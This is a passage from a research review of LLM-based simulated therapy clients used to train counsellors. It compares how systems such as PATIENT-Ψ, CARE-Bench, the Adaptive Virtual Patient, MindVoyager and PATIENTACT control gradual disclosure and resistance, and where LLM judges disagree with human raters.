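Sabour and colleagues later tried a similar check on PATIENT-Ψ, with GPT-4o playing both the client and the counsellor. They also added an estimate of the client's trust, which affected how much the client cooperated and disclosed. With a competent CBT counsellor, the score for appropriate resistance rose from 2.44 to 3.22 out of 5, and replies shrank from 86 tokens to 53. The cost of a session tripled, from 5 to 15 US cents. The naturalness score rose with the competent counsellor but fell from 3.94 to 2.96 with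 a dismissive one. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave all these scores. Sabour and colleagues describe the changes as differences in behaviour, not as improvements, and some of the changes may be due to the trust estimate rather than the check.

### CARE-Bench: rules for 500 clients

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on a much larger scale in *CARE-Bench*. To test AI counsellors, they built 500 profiles of Chinese-speaking clients from published counselling cases. Ten psychologists talked to these clients, played by Qwen2.5-Max, and commented on their strengths and weaknesses. The system turned the comments into rules for each profile. Two psychologists worked on each client until both found it good enough. The average client had five rules, and one had 22.

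The rules depend heavily on the client being played. One rule for playing a child is to use short, direct language without much detail. Another, for an emotionally unstable client who is neither open nor agreeable, is to object stubbornly to suggestions at first, then show signs of helplessness.

Qwen2.5-Max generates each reply in two steps, closely following Roleplay-doh. It first drafts the reply from the profile, the rules and a description of how the client speaks. It then checks the draft against yes/no questions and revises it where needed.

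The drafting prompt also contains default rules for all 500 clients. The clients should not say more than 50 words at a time, thank the counsellor repeatedly, be too aware of their own emotions and needs, or ask for help on their own initiative. Roleplay-doh's counsellors had disagreed on whether clients should do this last thing, and only three of their 25 clients matched the rule against it. The four rules cover all three kinds of drift.

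To test the psychologists' rules, two psychology professionals held conversations of at least ten turns with 50 of the clients, with and without the rules. They rated the clients on almost the same seven-point scales as Roleplay-doh's judges used. With the rules, the score for authenticity rose by 0.40 from 5.85, resemblance to a typical case by 0.36 from 5.60, and challenging the counsellor by 0.25 from 3.83. All the improvements were statistically significant.

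The gain in challenge is close to the 0.22 that Roleplay-doh's blinded judges reported, which was not significant. Both results suggest that individual rules make a client slightly harder to counsel. CARE-Bench's clients started from a higher level, perhaps because the raters talked to them instead of only reading transcripts. The default rules may have applied in both conditions, in which case the test measured only what the individual rules added. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the two raters knew which version they were talking to. With only two raters, the result could also reflect their personal tastes.

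Their own example of an improvement is debatable. When asked what is going on, a client without the rules says only that he has been arguing a lot with his wife. With the rules, he sighs, adds that married life feels dull and says that he is "really frustrated". This suits his profile, which describes him as volatile. But he also volunteers more and names his emotion, which a counsellor in the Roleplay-doh study had criticised as unrealistic.

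A later paper, *When Clients Stop Following* (2026), argues that PATIENT-Ψ, Roleplay-doh and similar systems fail to capture how resistance changes in response to the counsellor. This is only partly fair to Roleplay-doh, because a rule such as "hesitate when encouraged" does make the client react to what the counsellor has just said, although it applies in the same way to the first encouraging remark and the tenth. CARE-Bench's rule for the stubborn client goes further by requiring him to soften later, but it doesn't specify when, or what the counsellor must do first. The check considers one reply at a time, so a client who gave way in his second reply might still pass.

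## Does an instruction to open up slowly hold?

Like CARE-Bench's rule for the stubborn client, an instruction to open up gradually doesn't specify the timing. The model has to estimate how much trust the counsellor has earned and how much a client with that much trust would say.

In the Adaptive Virtual Patient, a state module decides when the client opens up, rather than the model that plays the client. The module scores each trainee turn, keeps a running total and releases sensitive topics only when the total passes fixed thresholds. In *The Empirically Grounded Adaptive Virtual Patient for Psychotherapy Training*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this client with one that ran on a prompt alone, and ran a follow-up with a client whose prompt told it to open up gradually. All the clients ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

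### The running total

After each trainee turn, GPT-4o-mini gives the trainee 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four skills:

- interpretation, which means showing an understanding of what the client is going through
- emotional reaction, which means expressing warmth or concern
- reflection, which means restating or building on what the client said
- exploration, which means inviting the client to say more

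The first three count as empathy. The module then adds this amount to the total:

0.2 × (0.15 + interpretation + emotional reaction + reflection + 3 × exploration + noise)

The noise is a random number, usually between −0.2 and 0.2. The client is guarded when the total is below 4.5, moderately open from 4.5, and able to share sensitive material from 10.

Suppose a trainee says "I'm sorry to hear that. What happened?" and scores one point for emotional reaction and one for exploration. Without noise, the turn adds 0.2 × (0.15 + 1 + 3) = 0.83. If every turn adds the same amount, the total is 4.15 after five turns and 4.98 after six, so the client becomes moderately open on the sixth turn. The total is 9.96 after twelve turns, just short of the upper threshold, and 10.79 after thirteen. The table shows the timing for other trainees, calculated in the same way.

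| Points earned in every turn | Added per turn | Moderately open on turn | Sensitive topics released on turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 150 | 334 |
| 1 for emotional reaction | 0.23 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 for exploration | 0.63 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 for emotional reaction, 1 for exploration | 0.83 | 6 | 13 |
| 2 for exploration | 1.23 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 for all four skills | 2.43 | 2 | 5 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues write that skilled counselling takes at least six to eight turns to reach the middle level, but a trainee with full marks would need only two turns under their formula.

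The formula also rewards questions heavily. The scoring guide counts "What happened?" as weak exploration, worth one point. A trainee who only repeated that question would unlock the most sensitive material on turn 16 without expressing any sympathy. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a trainee can keep raising the total by repeating a single skill.

A bad turn does not lower the total either. Even a dismissive remark, which earns no points, adds about 0.03 to it. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, describes a newer simulator in which the patient's trust rises if the clinician is considerate, stays the same if they are neutral and falls if they are dismissive.

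### What each level releases

The level changes the list of topics in the client's prompt and the instruction on how openly to talk. One of the study's two clients is Sam, a teacher in her thirties who has had bad experiences with therapy. At the guarded level, her prompt mentions only that work is stressful, things at home feel tense and she has nobody to talk to. It also instructs the model to keep her answers short and vague and to share nothing personal.

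At the middle level, the prompt adds her fights with her girlfriend and a lesson that ended with a rowdy class, and it allows some personal detail. Only the top-level prompt includes a recent barbecue where she looked at the fire and thought about killing herself.

Until then, the model cannot reveal the barbecue because it has not been in the prompt. This is the main difference from an instruction to open up slowly, where the prompt includes the secret and the model is told to withhold it. Sabour and colleagues also keep material out of the prompt, but they set a separate trust threshold for each memory.

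Withholding topics protects particular facts, but it does not guarantee a guarded client, because GPT-4o-mini could still invent a painful story or talk too freely about a harmless subject. The levels are also not completely separate. The other client, Alex, is grieving for her younger brother, and her topic list includes the car accident that killed him only at the top level, but the instruction for the middle level already mentions it.

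### Where the weights come from

The weights are based on real therapy. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) had language models score about 2,000 hours of transcripts, then estimated how the therapist's behaviour in one turn related to the client's disclosure in the next, using 119,233 utterances from 37 clients.

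Empathy and exploration had equal standardised coefficients of 0.086, so a therapist turn one standard deviation above average on either measure went with a reply less than a tenth of a standard deviation more open. Empathy was the average of three component scores, while exploration was a single score. This is probably why the client's formula gives exploration a weight of 3 and each empathy component a weight of 1, which makes exploration and empathy as a whole count equally.

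These data support only part of the design, because they link one therapist turn to the client's next reply, whereas the module adds up turns over a whole session. Rapport in the previous session was unrelated to disclosure, so the transcripts do not directly support the idea that trust accumulates, although rapport within a session might have a different effect. The associations may also run the other way, with therapists asking more questions when a client is already opening up. Chen, Swartz and colleagues caution that practical uses of their findings would need evidence of stronger associations.

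The scoring is fairly reliable but has not been clinically validated. GPT-4o-mini's scores for the four skills and for disclosure agreed with those of trained psychology students (intraclass correlations of 0.60 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The Adaptive Virtual Patient paper calls these students experts, but the original study warns against reading the figures as agreement with expert clinical judgement.

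### Eighty sessions with two kinds of client

Thirteen licensed practitioners and seven clinical students each talked to four clients, an adaptive and a prompt-only version of both Sam and Alex. They did not know which versions were adaptive. The 80 sessions contained 1,033 turns. GPT-4o-mini labelled every client reply as guarded (1), moderately open (2) or sensitive (3).

| | Adaptive client | Prompt-only client |
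|---|---|---|
| Average disclosure at the start | 1.03 | 1.72 |
| Four-fifths of the way through | 2.00 | 2.28 |
| At the end | 1.75 | 1.68 |
| Share of guarded replies | 47% | 18% |
| Share of sensitive replies | 12% | 38% |

The prompt-only client's average disclosure rose from 1.72 to 2.28 by the four-fifths mark of a session, though much less steadily than the adaptive client's. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe the prompt-only client's disclosure as flat, which is true if one compares only the start and end of a session, but both versions disclosed less as people said goodbye. Up to the four-fifths mark, the two versions rose by similar amounts for Sam (0.85 for adaptive and 0.65 for prompt-only), but not for Alex (1.10 and 0.39).

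The clients therefore differed most clearly in how they began. The adaptive client starts low by design, because even a perfect first turn adds only about 2.43 to the total, and the client stays guarded until the total reaches 4.5. The steady rise afterwards is better evidence that the module worked.

### Did the replies match the level?

The researchers also compared each reply's label with the level the module had calculated. The two agreed in 65.1% of the adaptive client's turns and 31.1% of the prompt-only client's turns. The module calculated a level for the prompt-only client too, but the program did not put it in the prompt, so the 31.1% does not show a failure to follow it.

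Based on the published counts, two unrelated sets of labels with the same frequencies would agree in about 31% of turns by chance, so the observed 31.1% is little evidence of control. For the adaptive client, chance agreement would be about 37%, so its 65.1% reflects real but imperfect control.

That control was strongest when the client was supposed to hold back. At the guarded level, 83% of the adaptive client's replies were guarded, and at the middle level, 66% were moderately open. Once the module had released the sensitive topics, only 33% of the replies were sensitive. That low figure is partly natural, since a client who has admitted to suicidal thoughts will not mention them in every reply. But the module can only reliably stop the client from mentioning a topic, by withholding it. Releasing the topic doesn't guarantee that the client will bring it up.

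All these figures depend heavily on GPT-4o-mini, which played the clients, scored the trainees and labelled the disclosure. The researchers had checked its labels against human ones on real therapy transcripts, but simulated clients may talk differently. If the model mistakes fluent small talk for openness, for example, the error could affect both how the clients talk and how their disclosure is labelled.

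### What the prompt-only client was missing

Chen, Wang and colleagues concede that a client was likely to disclose early when its prompt contained every sensitive topic and no instruction to hold back. The live sessions therefore show that a module works better than no guidance on disclosure, but not whether a written guideline could have worked as well.

The smoking study by Zhu and colleagues, which used the newer GPT-5.2, has the same gap. It compared clients that had their whole profile in the prompt with clients whose reasons, obstacles and next steps the program released one at a time. The second group disclosed more slowly. But the prompt for the full-profile clients described the client as ambivalent about quitting and asked only for short, consistent replies. It did not tell the client to save anything for later.

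### Replaying the sessions with an instruction

To test such an instruction, Chen, Wang and colleagues took the 1,033 recorded trainee turns and sent them, word for word, to five versions of the client:

- the adaptive client
- a client whose fixed prompt contained only the guarded-level topics
- a client told to begin guarded and open up gradually as trust developed
- a client whose prompt stated the current level, but without the module's control over topics
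- a client that moved through the three levels on a schedule, whatever the trainee said

The client told to open up gradually gave sensitive replies in 42% of turns, compared with 15% for the adaptive client. Only 17% of its replies were guarded, compared with 53% of the adaptive client's. Given the same trainee turn, it disclosed more than the adaptive client 65% of the time. On these figures, GPT-4o-mini did not follow the instruction well.

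These results do not show that the instruction was useless, because the replay had no client with the same topics and no instruction. In the live sessions, the prompt-only client gave sensitive replies in 38% of turns and guarded ones in 18%, almost the same as the instructed client in the replay. Chen, Wang and colleagues advise against comparing live and replayed sessions, so this similarity is only weak evidence that the instruction changed very little. Their own check shows why. When they generated the adaptive client's replies again, the new reply got the same label as the original in only 54% of turns, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance.

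The recorded trainees also could not react to the new client. Suppose the original client mentioned the barbecue in her third reply, and the trainee said, "That sounds frightening. How often do you have those thoughts?" In the replay, the trainee asks the same question even if the new client has talked only about work, which pulls the conversation towards suicide. A live trainee would have asked about work, and the client might have stayed guarded for longer. The adaptive client was asked the same misplaced questions, but its prompt didn't yet contain the answers.

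The paper is also unclear about what the instructed client had in its prompt. In one place, it describes this client as the original prompt-only client with an added instruction, which would mean the prompt contained every sensitive topic. The appendix seems to describe it as the client with only guarded-level topics, plus the instruction. If the appendix is right, many of the sensitive replies must have contained invented material, which would be a different fault from failing to keep a secret.

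Even a perfect comparison of the adaptive and instructed clients would not show why the adaptive one did better. Its module withholds topics, but it also replaces a vague instruction with a strict one for the current level. "Share nothing personal now" is easier to follow than "open up as trust develops", because the model doesn't have to judge how much trust there is. Results for the client that received the level without control over its topics could separate these two explanations. Results for the client on a schedule could show whether disclosure needs to depend on the trainee's skill. The paper plots disclosure for all five clients but gives percentages only for the adaptive and instructed ones.

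Chen, Wang and colleagues call the replay initial evidence and say the comparison needs a more rigorous test. The obvious test would be to have trainees talk live to simulated clients with the same topics, with and without the instruction to open up slowly.

### Questions mattered more than empathy

The module is supposed to reward both empathy and exploratory questions, so the researchers tested which of them preceded a change in the client's openness. Each extra point for exploration was associated with a rise of 0.281 in the adaptive client's disclosure from one reply to the next, while each extra point for empathy was associated with a rise of 0.004, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper reports that the effect of exploration was about 78 times that of empathy, but this ratio means little because the empathy figure is so close to zero.

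This result seems odd for a client whose formula counts empathy. One likely reason is that the level changes at most twice in a session, so most changes between consecutive replies are unrelated to the total. They reflect how GPT-4o-mini answers the latest remark, and a question invites an answer more directly than sympathy does. The prompt-only client, which has no module affecting its replies, showed a weaker tendency in the same direction (0.139 per point, not quite significant).

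Exploration and empathy together explained only about 4% of the variation in these changes. Up to the four-fifths mark, the adaptive client's disclosure rose by 0.85 in the 20 sessions where trainees scored higher for skill and by 0.60 in the other 20, but the difference was not significant. The study gives good evidence that the client opened up gradually, and weaker evidence that skilled counselling sped this up.

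Using the recorded scores and replies, the researchers also recalculated the levels with other weights. Agreement between the level and the reply fell from 65.1% to 57.9% when only exploration counted, to 54.6% when all four skills had equal weight, and to 49.3% when only empathy counted. They take this as support for the original weights.

But the comparison favours those weights. The adaptive client wrote its replies using the levels those weights produced, so levels from other weights would fit the replies less well. The alternatives also added fewer points per turn, while the thresholds stayed the same. When only empathy counted, no session reached the top level. A fairer test would adjust the thresholds to each set of weights and run new sessions.

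### A guarded client can seem unresponsive

After each session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how far the client had gradually become more open in response to their empathy, which is the change the module is meant to produce. The adaptive Sam scored 2.70, lower than the prompt-only Sam's 3.20, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). For Alex, the adaptive version scored slightly higher, 4.00 against 3.75.

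The low score for the adaptive Sam came from the practitioners, who gave her 2.85 and the prompt-only version 3.62. The students gave both 2.43. When participants had to choose, 15 of the 20 named the prompt-only Sam as more responsive. For Alex, 11 of the 20 chose the prompt-only version, despite its lower average rating.

Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that slow disclosure is hard to notice in a short session, particularly with a hostile client. Sessions with the adaptive clients averaged 14.3 turns. A trainee who earned 0.83 points per turn would have received vague answers for the first five turns and unlocked the sensitive topics just before the end.

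Another possible explanation is that the participants were right. The question was specifically about empathy, and the regression found almost no link between empathy and the adaptive client's next reply. A participant who said something warm to Sam and got another short answer had little reason to think the remark had helped, even if the hidden total had risen. Real clients also give small signs of growing trust, such as a longer answer or a softer tone, before they reveal anything important. A module with only three levels cannot produce these signs within a level.

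The two versions of Sam scored almost the same for realism, 4.05 for the adaptive one and 3.95 for the prompt-only one. The adaptive Alex scored 4.55 and the prompt-only Alex 4.20. In the final choices, the versions differed most in difficulty. Of the 20 participants, 13 found the adaptive Sam more challenging and 18 found the adaptive Alex more challenging. One therapist thought the prompt-only Sam would suit "a VERY new trainee" and the adaptive one a more advanced trainee.

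## Withholding parts of the client's history until trust grows

The Adaptive Virtual Patient opens up in three large steps, and each step applies to everything the client might say. A real person may talk freely about poor sleep and still refuse to discuss a parent. Several research groups have therefore built simulators that decide, before every reply, what the client will do and which parts of its history it will use. These designs differ in whether the model can still read the parts the client is withholding.

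### A client who changes in stages

Yang and colleagues designed their simulator for motivational interviewing. Its client profile lists background facts, a reason that could motivate the client to change, beliefs that hinder change, and any plans the client would accept. It also sets how receptive the client is to the counsellor, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The client starts in precontemplation, a stage in which it does not see its behaviour as a problem. When the counsellor mentions the client's particular reason for changing, the client moves to contemplation and begins to consider changing. When the counsellor has dealt with its doubts, the client moves to preparation and discusses plans. After each counsellor remark, a language model checks whether the client should move to the next stage.

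The program then chooses the client's next action. In precontemplation, the client can deny the problem, play it down, blame something else, share information or make polite conversation. A language model estimates how likely each action is at this point, and the program averages each estimate with how often filmed clients at the same stage and level of receptivity took that action. If the model gives denial a 10% chance but those filmed clients denied the problem 30% of the time, the simulated client has a 20% chance of denying it. Averaging makes the client less cooperative than the model would by default, but closes only half the gap between the model and the filmed clients.

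Some actions, such as sharing information or hesitating, need material from the profile, so a further step picks one fact, belief or plan for the reply. The program tells the model to use that item, but the prompt that generates the reply still contains the whole profile.

One filmed client, Nick, is a teenager who has tried beer once or twice and hopes to play soccer in college. In the film, the counsellor lists several risks of alcohol, and Nick says he had not thought about how drinking would affect his sport. When GPT-3.5 played Nick from a plain profile prompt, he brought up the danger to his soccer career in his fourth reply and decided to avoid alcohol in his fifth. In the staged version, Nick waited for the counsellor to mention sport and ended the conversation without making a plan.

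The table compares clients from a plain profile prompt with clients from the full simulator, over all 86 cases.

| Client | Average receptivity | Motivated by turn 20 | Average turn at which motivation appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain profile prompt | 4.12 | 96% | 10 |
| GPT-3.5, full simulator | 3.32 | 69% | 19 |
| GPT-4o, plain profile prompt | 4.05 | 90% | 10 |
| GPT-4o, full simulator | 3.24 | 61% | 20 |
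| Person in the filmed session | 3.27 | 48% | 28 |

The extra steps closed roughly half the gap in pace. Receptivity matched the films almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence of realism than it seems, because the simulator took its action frequencies from the same films and the people in them were actors.

Four co-authors, all with counselling experience, rated sessions for six clients. The full simulator scored 3.16 out of 5 for realism, compared with 2.38 for the plain profile prompt and 4.72 for the filmed clients. The receptivity setting also worked much better than it had as a line in a prompt. Clients set to 1, 3 and 5 were rated 1.3, 3.0 and 4.3 on average.

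The rule for leaving precontemplation is odd for motivational interviewing because the counsellor, rather than the client, has to name the reason for changing. A trainee could therefore succeed by mentioning health, money, family and sport in turn, while a skilled counsellor who never mentions sport could fail to move Nick out of this stage. In the standard version, the client also never moves back a stage, so a trainee who becomes pushy later doesn't lose any progress.

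### MindVoyager

In *Can You Share Your Story?*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2025) first tried to make GPT-4o-mini reticent through instructions alone, telling it to play a client with low openness and little awareness of their own thoughts. GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, still rated the client 4.28 out of 5 for openness and 4.15 for self-awareness.

Their simulator, MindVoyager, therefore leaves some details about the client out of the prompt at first. The client starts with one to three situations from its life, and without its core beliefs, coping strategies or formative history. Every four turns, another model scores the rapport between client and therapist, and if the score is high, the client receives another situation. If the therapist asks a searching enough question, the client receives all the hidden beliefs and history at once. One weakness is that the rapport score depends mainly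 on how openly the client has been talking, so the client must open up before it receives more to disclose.

Three psychology experts compared MindVoyager with PATIENT-Ψ, which keeps the whole client profile in the prompt. They found MindVoyager's clients more humanlike in 72% of comparisons when it simulated easy clients and in 92% when it simulated hard ones. The two simulators differ in several ways, so this preference does not show how much the hidden material contributed.

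### How PATIENTACT builds a history

PATIENTACT, which Sabour and colleagues published in August 2026, gives each memory its own trust threshold. It also starts from a fuller profile based on the 5Ps, a method of case formulation that explains how a problem arose and what keeps it going.

One sample profile describes Sofia Ramirez, a student who works part-time in food service:

- Her presenting problem is poor sleep, crying, numbness and thoughts of death without immediate intent.
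- The precipitating factors, which brought her to therapy now, include a recent attempt to tell someone how bad things were, which went badly.
- The predisposing factors, which made her vulnerable, include an attempt at 13 to tell a caregiver she was overwhelmed. The caregiver said she was being dramatic.
- A perpetuating factor is her habit of hinting at distress to test people. If the response feels wrong, she withdraws and ends up more alone.
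- Her protective factors include having come to therapy voluntarily.

The profile also covers her beliefs, the thoughts that come to her in distress, how she copes, and what she expects from a therapist. Ten annotators with a background in psychology gave 40 such profiles an average score of 4.43 out of 5 for clinical plausibility.

GPT-5.4 then divides up the profile. The client's prompt always contains what a person would readily reveal, such as the current problem, coping habits and attitude to the therapist. The rest becomes separate memories, each with a trust threshold, a list of topics that make it relevant, and a flag if raising the subject too early should make the client uncomfortable.

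Trust runs from 1 to 4 and starts at 2.5. The client can mention physical symptoms from the start, since these require a trust level of only about 2. The client can share beliefs and distressing thoughts at about 3, and the deepest memories at 4.

### One remark through the steps

Suppose Sofia's counsellor asks, "Have you told your family how bad it's got?" The choices below are invented, but they follow the published prompts.

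1. The program looks for memories about confiding in people. It finds Sofia's habit of withdrawing, with a threshold of 2.5, and the caregiver's remark, with a threshold of 4. Her trust is 2.5, so she can use only the habit. The caregiver memory carries a discomfort mark, so the program notes that the counsellor is close to a sensitive subject.
2. A language model chooses Sofia's emotional reaction from seven options, including understood, hopeful, challenged and scared. It decides that she is scared, and strongly so.
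3. The model chooses one of eight behaviours, such as telling a story, exploring a feeling, discussing plans or resisting. The instructions make resistance likely when a strong reaction meets low trust, or when the question touches a blocked memory. Sofia resists.
4. The model chooses a form of resistance that suits her. Sofia tends to shut down, so she says very little.
5. The program attaches these choices and the available memory to the counsellor's message. GPT-4o writes the reply: "Not really. It's... never mind."
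6. The model judges what the counsellor's remark did to Sofia's trust. A reasonable question leaves it at 2.5.

When GPT-4o writes Sofia's reply, it is given only a description of how she feels and behaves. The description leaves out the caregiver's remark, so the model can't reveal that part of her history.

If the counsellor now says, "We can leave that for today", Sofia's trust may rise by 0.25, because the counsellor has respected her reluctance. If the counsellor presses her, trust may fall by 0.25 or 0.5. Reaching the caregiver memory would take six small gains or three large ones, with no losses. Ordinary sympathy and sensible follow-up questions don't affect her trust. A trainee therefore can't get Sofia to reveal her history by asking "What happened?" every turn, a tactic that would eventually work on the Adaptive Virtual Patient.

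Sabour and colleagues based the trust scale on research into real counselling, where trust tended to grow in small steps and fall in larger ones. But their program allows the same step sizes in both directions, so losses are larger than gains only if the model judging trust assigns them larger values.

### Resistance that looks like drift

The forms of resistance come from Akira Otani's 1989 classification, which has a fourth group besides quantity, content and style. In this group, clients break the basic rules of counselling by missing appointments, delaying payment or asking for personal favours (Watson, 2006, *Addressing Client Resistance*).

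PATIENTACT leaves out this fourth group, most of which can't appear in a single text session. It takes seven patterns from the other three groups: saying little, changing the subject, staying on surface facts, intellectualising, hostility, defensiveness, and agreeing without engaging.

Intellectualising and empty agreement look very much like drift. A client who intellectualises uses analysis or clinical language to avoid feeling anything, and Watson also counts repeated technical terms as a form of resistance. A client who says "I suppose that's my core belief" may be keeping a painful subject at a distance, and one who agrees with every suggestion may be waiting for the session to end. A guideline that bans clinical terms or quick agreement would rule out such clients.

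They are also hard to recognise in a transcript, because empty agreement and over-agreement can use the same words. PATIENTACT chooses the pattern in a separate step, so a supervisor with access to that choice could tell which one the trainee had encountered. With a client that runs on a prompt alone, the supervisor may have no record of such a choice to check.

None of the seven patterns covers the last-minute disclosure from Otani's list, in which a client mentions something important just as the session ends. Including it would give trainees good practice in pacing.

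### Comparison with three other simulators

Sabour and colleagues wrote 40 clinical situations, half about depression and half about anxiety. Four simulators, all running on GPT-4o, each played a client in every situation for 15 turns with the same simulated therapist. Three of them were PATIENT-Ψ, which kept a fixed profile and style, AnnaAgent, which adjusted the client's emotions during the session, and the staged simulator by Yang and colleagues.

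Annotators with a background in psychology then rated 20 conversations from each simulator on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which simulator had produced them. Three annotators rated each conversation.

| Quality | PATIENTACT | PATIENT-Ψ | AnnaAgent | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.37 | 3.98 | 3.90 | 3.57 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.65 | 3.50 | 3.05 |
| Authenticity of resistance | 3.82 | 3.02 | 3.08 | 3.15 |
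| Emotional authenticity | 4.15 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 2.73 |
| Behavioural realism | 4.15 | 3.52 | 3.37 | 2.83 |

PATIENTACT's lead over the next best simulator was statistically significant on every measure. On the resistance scale, where 3 meant "present but formulaic" and 4 meant "convincing", PATIENTACT scored close to 4 and the other three simulators scored close to 3.

In one sample case, an older woman has been criticised at work and is in conflict with her partner. By the fourth turn, PATIENT-Ψ's client explains that she acts cautiously around him for fear of upsetting him. By the seventh she proposes speaking up about something small, and later she feels a little lighter. PATIENTACT's client asks to talk about something else on the fourth turn and deflects again on the seventh. From about the tenth she asks the therapist to help her understand why she keeps second-guessing things. She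 takes longer to cooperate than PATIENT-Ψ's client, but still does so within one session.

The instructions for raters favoured PATIENTACT. To earn full marks for pace, a client had to be guarded early and share more after moments that built trust, which is the behaviour PATIENTACT's rules are meant to produce. A client who agreed with everything scored 1 for resistance, even though some real clients behave this way.

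PATIENT-Ψ, which has a fixed profile, did better than both AnnaAgent and the staged simulator on every measure except resistance, so adding changeable emotions or stages does not automatically make a client more realistic. However, the staged simulator was at a disadvantage because it is designed for a counsellor who discusses reasons for changing a behaviour such as drinking, and the therapist in this test had no such aim. In the sample case, the staged simulator ran out of things to say and filled its last turns with thanks and goodbyes.

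### Putting the history back in the prompt

Sabour and colleagues removed parts of PATIENTACT one at a time to find out which mattered. One version ignored the trust thresholds and supplied any relevant memory. Another put the whole profile into the prompt. A third kept the thresholds but skipped the choice of reaction, behaviour and form of resistance. The table gives the human ratings.

| Version | Pace of disclosure | Authenticity of resistance | Behavioural realism |
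|---|---|---|---|
| Complete PATIENTACT | 4.15 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| No trust thresholds | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.32 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| No choice of reaction or behaviour | 3.75 | 2.98 | 3.55 |

Resistance fell most when the model could read the full profile, dropping by more than a point to 2.78. PATIENTACT's standard client prompt includes an instruction not to "dump information" and to share only what feels natural. If the full-profile version kept that instruction, as seems likely, it was not enough to prevent this drop. MindVoyager's failed attempt to make GPT-4o-mini reticent by instruction and the replay test of the Adaptive Virtual Patient also suggest that instructions alone are insufficient.

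The test has a confound, though. When the whole profile is in the prompt, the program has no blocked memories, so it can't detect when the counsellor is near a sensitive subject, which is one of the main triggers for telling the client to resist. The client may therefore have resisted less convincingly because it received fewer instructions to resist, not because it failed to follow them. A better test would let the model read the whole profile but still tell it when to hold back. The version without trust thresholds has the same problem.

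Hiding memories was not enough either, because a client can still agree with everything the counsellor says when the model can't see part of the client's history. One version kept the thresholds but skipped the choice of behaviour. It disclosed the history at a fairly natural pace, but scored 2.98 for resistance, about the same as PATIENT-Ψ.

An instruction to open up slowly therefore requires one model to keep a secret, estimate how much trust the counsellor has earned, and behave like someone with something to hide, all at once. Leaving the secret out of the prompt prevents the model from revealing it. The other two tasks need a separate judgement of trust and a specific instruction for each reply. Someone with only a chat window could still apply part of this by leaving the client's most painful memory out of the prompt for a first session.

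The version without trust thresholds had the worst pace, slightly worse than the one with the whole profile in the prompt. One possible reason is that the program gave GPT-4o a painful memory as soon as the counsellor touched on it, which encouraged the client to reveal it.

Sabour and colleagues' figures don't strongly support their conclusion that a deeper profile improves realism more than changeable behaviour alone. With its full profile in the prompt, PATIENTACT scored 0.15 to 0.30 lower than PATIENT-Ψ on all five measures, even though its profiles explain far more about the client. A detailed causal history may even reduce realism when the prompt includes all of it, because it contains the insight that the client is supposed to lack.

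### When the LLM judge disagrees with people

GPT-5.4 rated all the conversations using the same guidelines as the human annotators. Its prompt also listed warning signs, such as a client who accepts every reframe with only token hesitation, repeats therapeutic language or moves neatly from problem to insight to plan. But it rated the version of PATIENTACT that does not choose a reaction and behaviour higher, while the annotators preferred the complete one.

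| Quality | People: complete | People: without the choice | GPT-5.4: complete | GPT-5.4: without the choice | Correlation between GPT-5.4 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.37 | 4.15 | 4.35 | 4.42 | 0.09 |
| Pace of disclosure | 4.15 | 3.75 | 4.42 | 4.75 | 0.29 |
| Authenticity of resistance | 3.82 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.45 | 0.22 |
| Emotional authenticity | 4.15 | 3.65 | 4.17 | 4.35 | 0.37 |
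| Behavioural realism | 4.15 | 3.55 | 3.85 | 3.92 | 0.33 |

The correlations come from the comparison of the four simulators, where GPT-5.4 again ranked the clients differently. It scored the staged simulator highest for resistance, at 3.83 against PATIENTACT's 3.25, and put PATIENT-Ψ first for coherence and pace. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the staged simulator's more structured resistance was easier for a model to recognise.

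Part of the low correlation reflects disagreement among the annotators, whose Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.41 to 0.53. But that disagreement alone would not explain why GPT-5.4's ratings reversed the annotators' preference on all five measures. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5.4's ratings to choose their final design, they would have dropped the step that made the resistance convincing.

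Using a judge from another model family may not solve this. In the original PATIENT-Ψ study, Llama 3 70B agreed with GPT-4 rather than the experts, so judges' preference for their own family's style can't be the whole explanation. In the PatientHub tests, Sabour and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge clients running on GPT-4o. It gave MindVoyager and PATIENT-Ψ the same score for appropriate resistance, 2.44 out of 5, although the experts recruited by Kim and colleagues had strongly preferred MindVoyager. Those experts judged the human likeness of clients running on GPT-4o-mini, so the two results are not directly comparable. Sabour and colleagues treat the judge's realism scores as illustrative only.

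This weakens several results on simulated clients. GPT-4 rated MindVoyager above a plain prompt in 88 of 100 cases and tied them in the other 12, but even a result that lopsided is weak evidence that a therapist would agree. ODRA's perfect realism scores from GPT-4o have the same weakness, and the rankings by its three psychologists deserve more weight. A judge that favours fluent, cooperative replies may also miss a failure, and could make a guideline that makes the client more hesitant look useless or harmful.

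LLM judges are more useful for narrow questions that people can check, such as whether the client accepted a suggestion or had mentioned a particular memory by turn five. Hoang and colleagues' stage labels, which professionals mostly agreed with, are closer to this kind of question. Some events, such as a client ending the session, can be recorded without a judge. PatientHub includes a simulator called CARS whose clients can do this, and with a dismissive therapist they left after an average of about five of the 15 turns.

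GPT-5.4's ratings did match human ratings on one important point. When the whole profile was in the prompt, the resistance score it gave fell from 3.25 to 2.67. Both kinds of rater therefore provide evidence that simulated clients resist less when the model can read their history.

### A therapist who never pushes

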